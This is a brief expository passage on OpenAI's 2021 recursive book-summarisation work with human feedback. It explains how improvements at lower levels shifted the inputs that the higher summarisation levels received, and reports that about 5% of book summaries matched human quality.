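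A 2021 OpenAI project on summarising books encountered this distribution shift. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to train a model to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones. Every improvement at the lowest level changed the text that the higher levels received, so running the full process after each round of training always gave the higher levels inputs from outside their earlier training distribution. The researchers did not measure the effect systematically, but they generally found that more training on the short passages also improved the summaries one level up.
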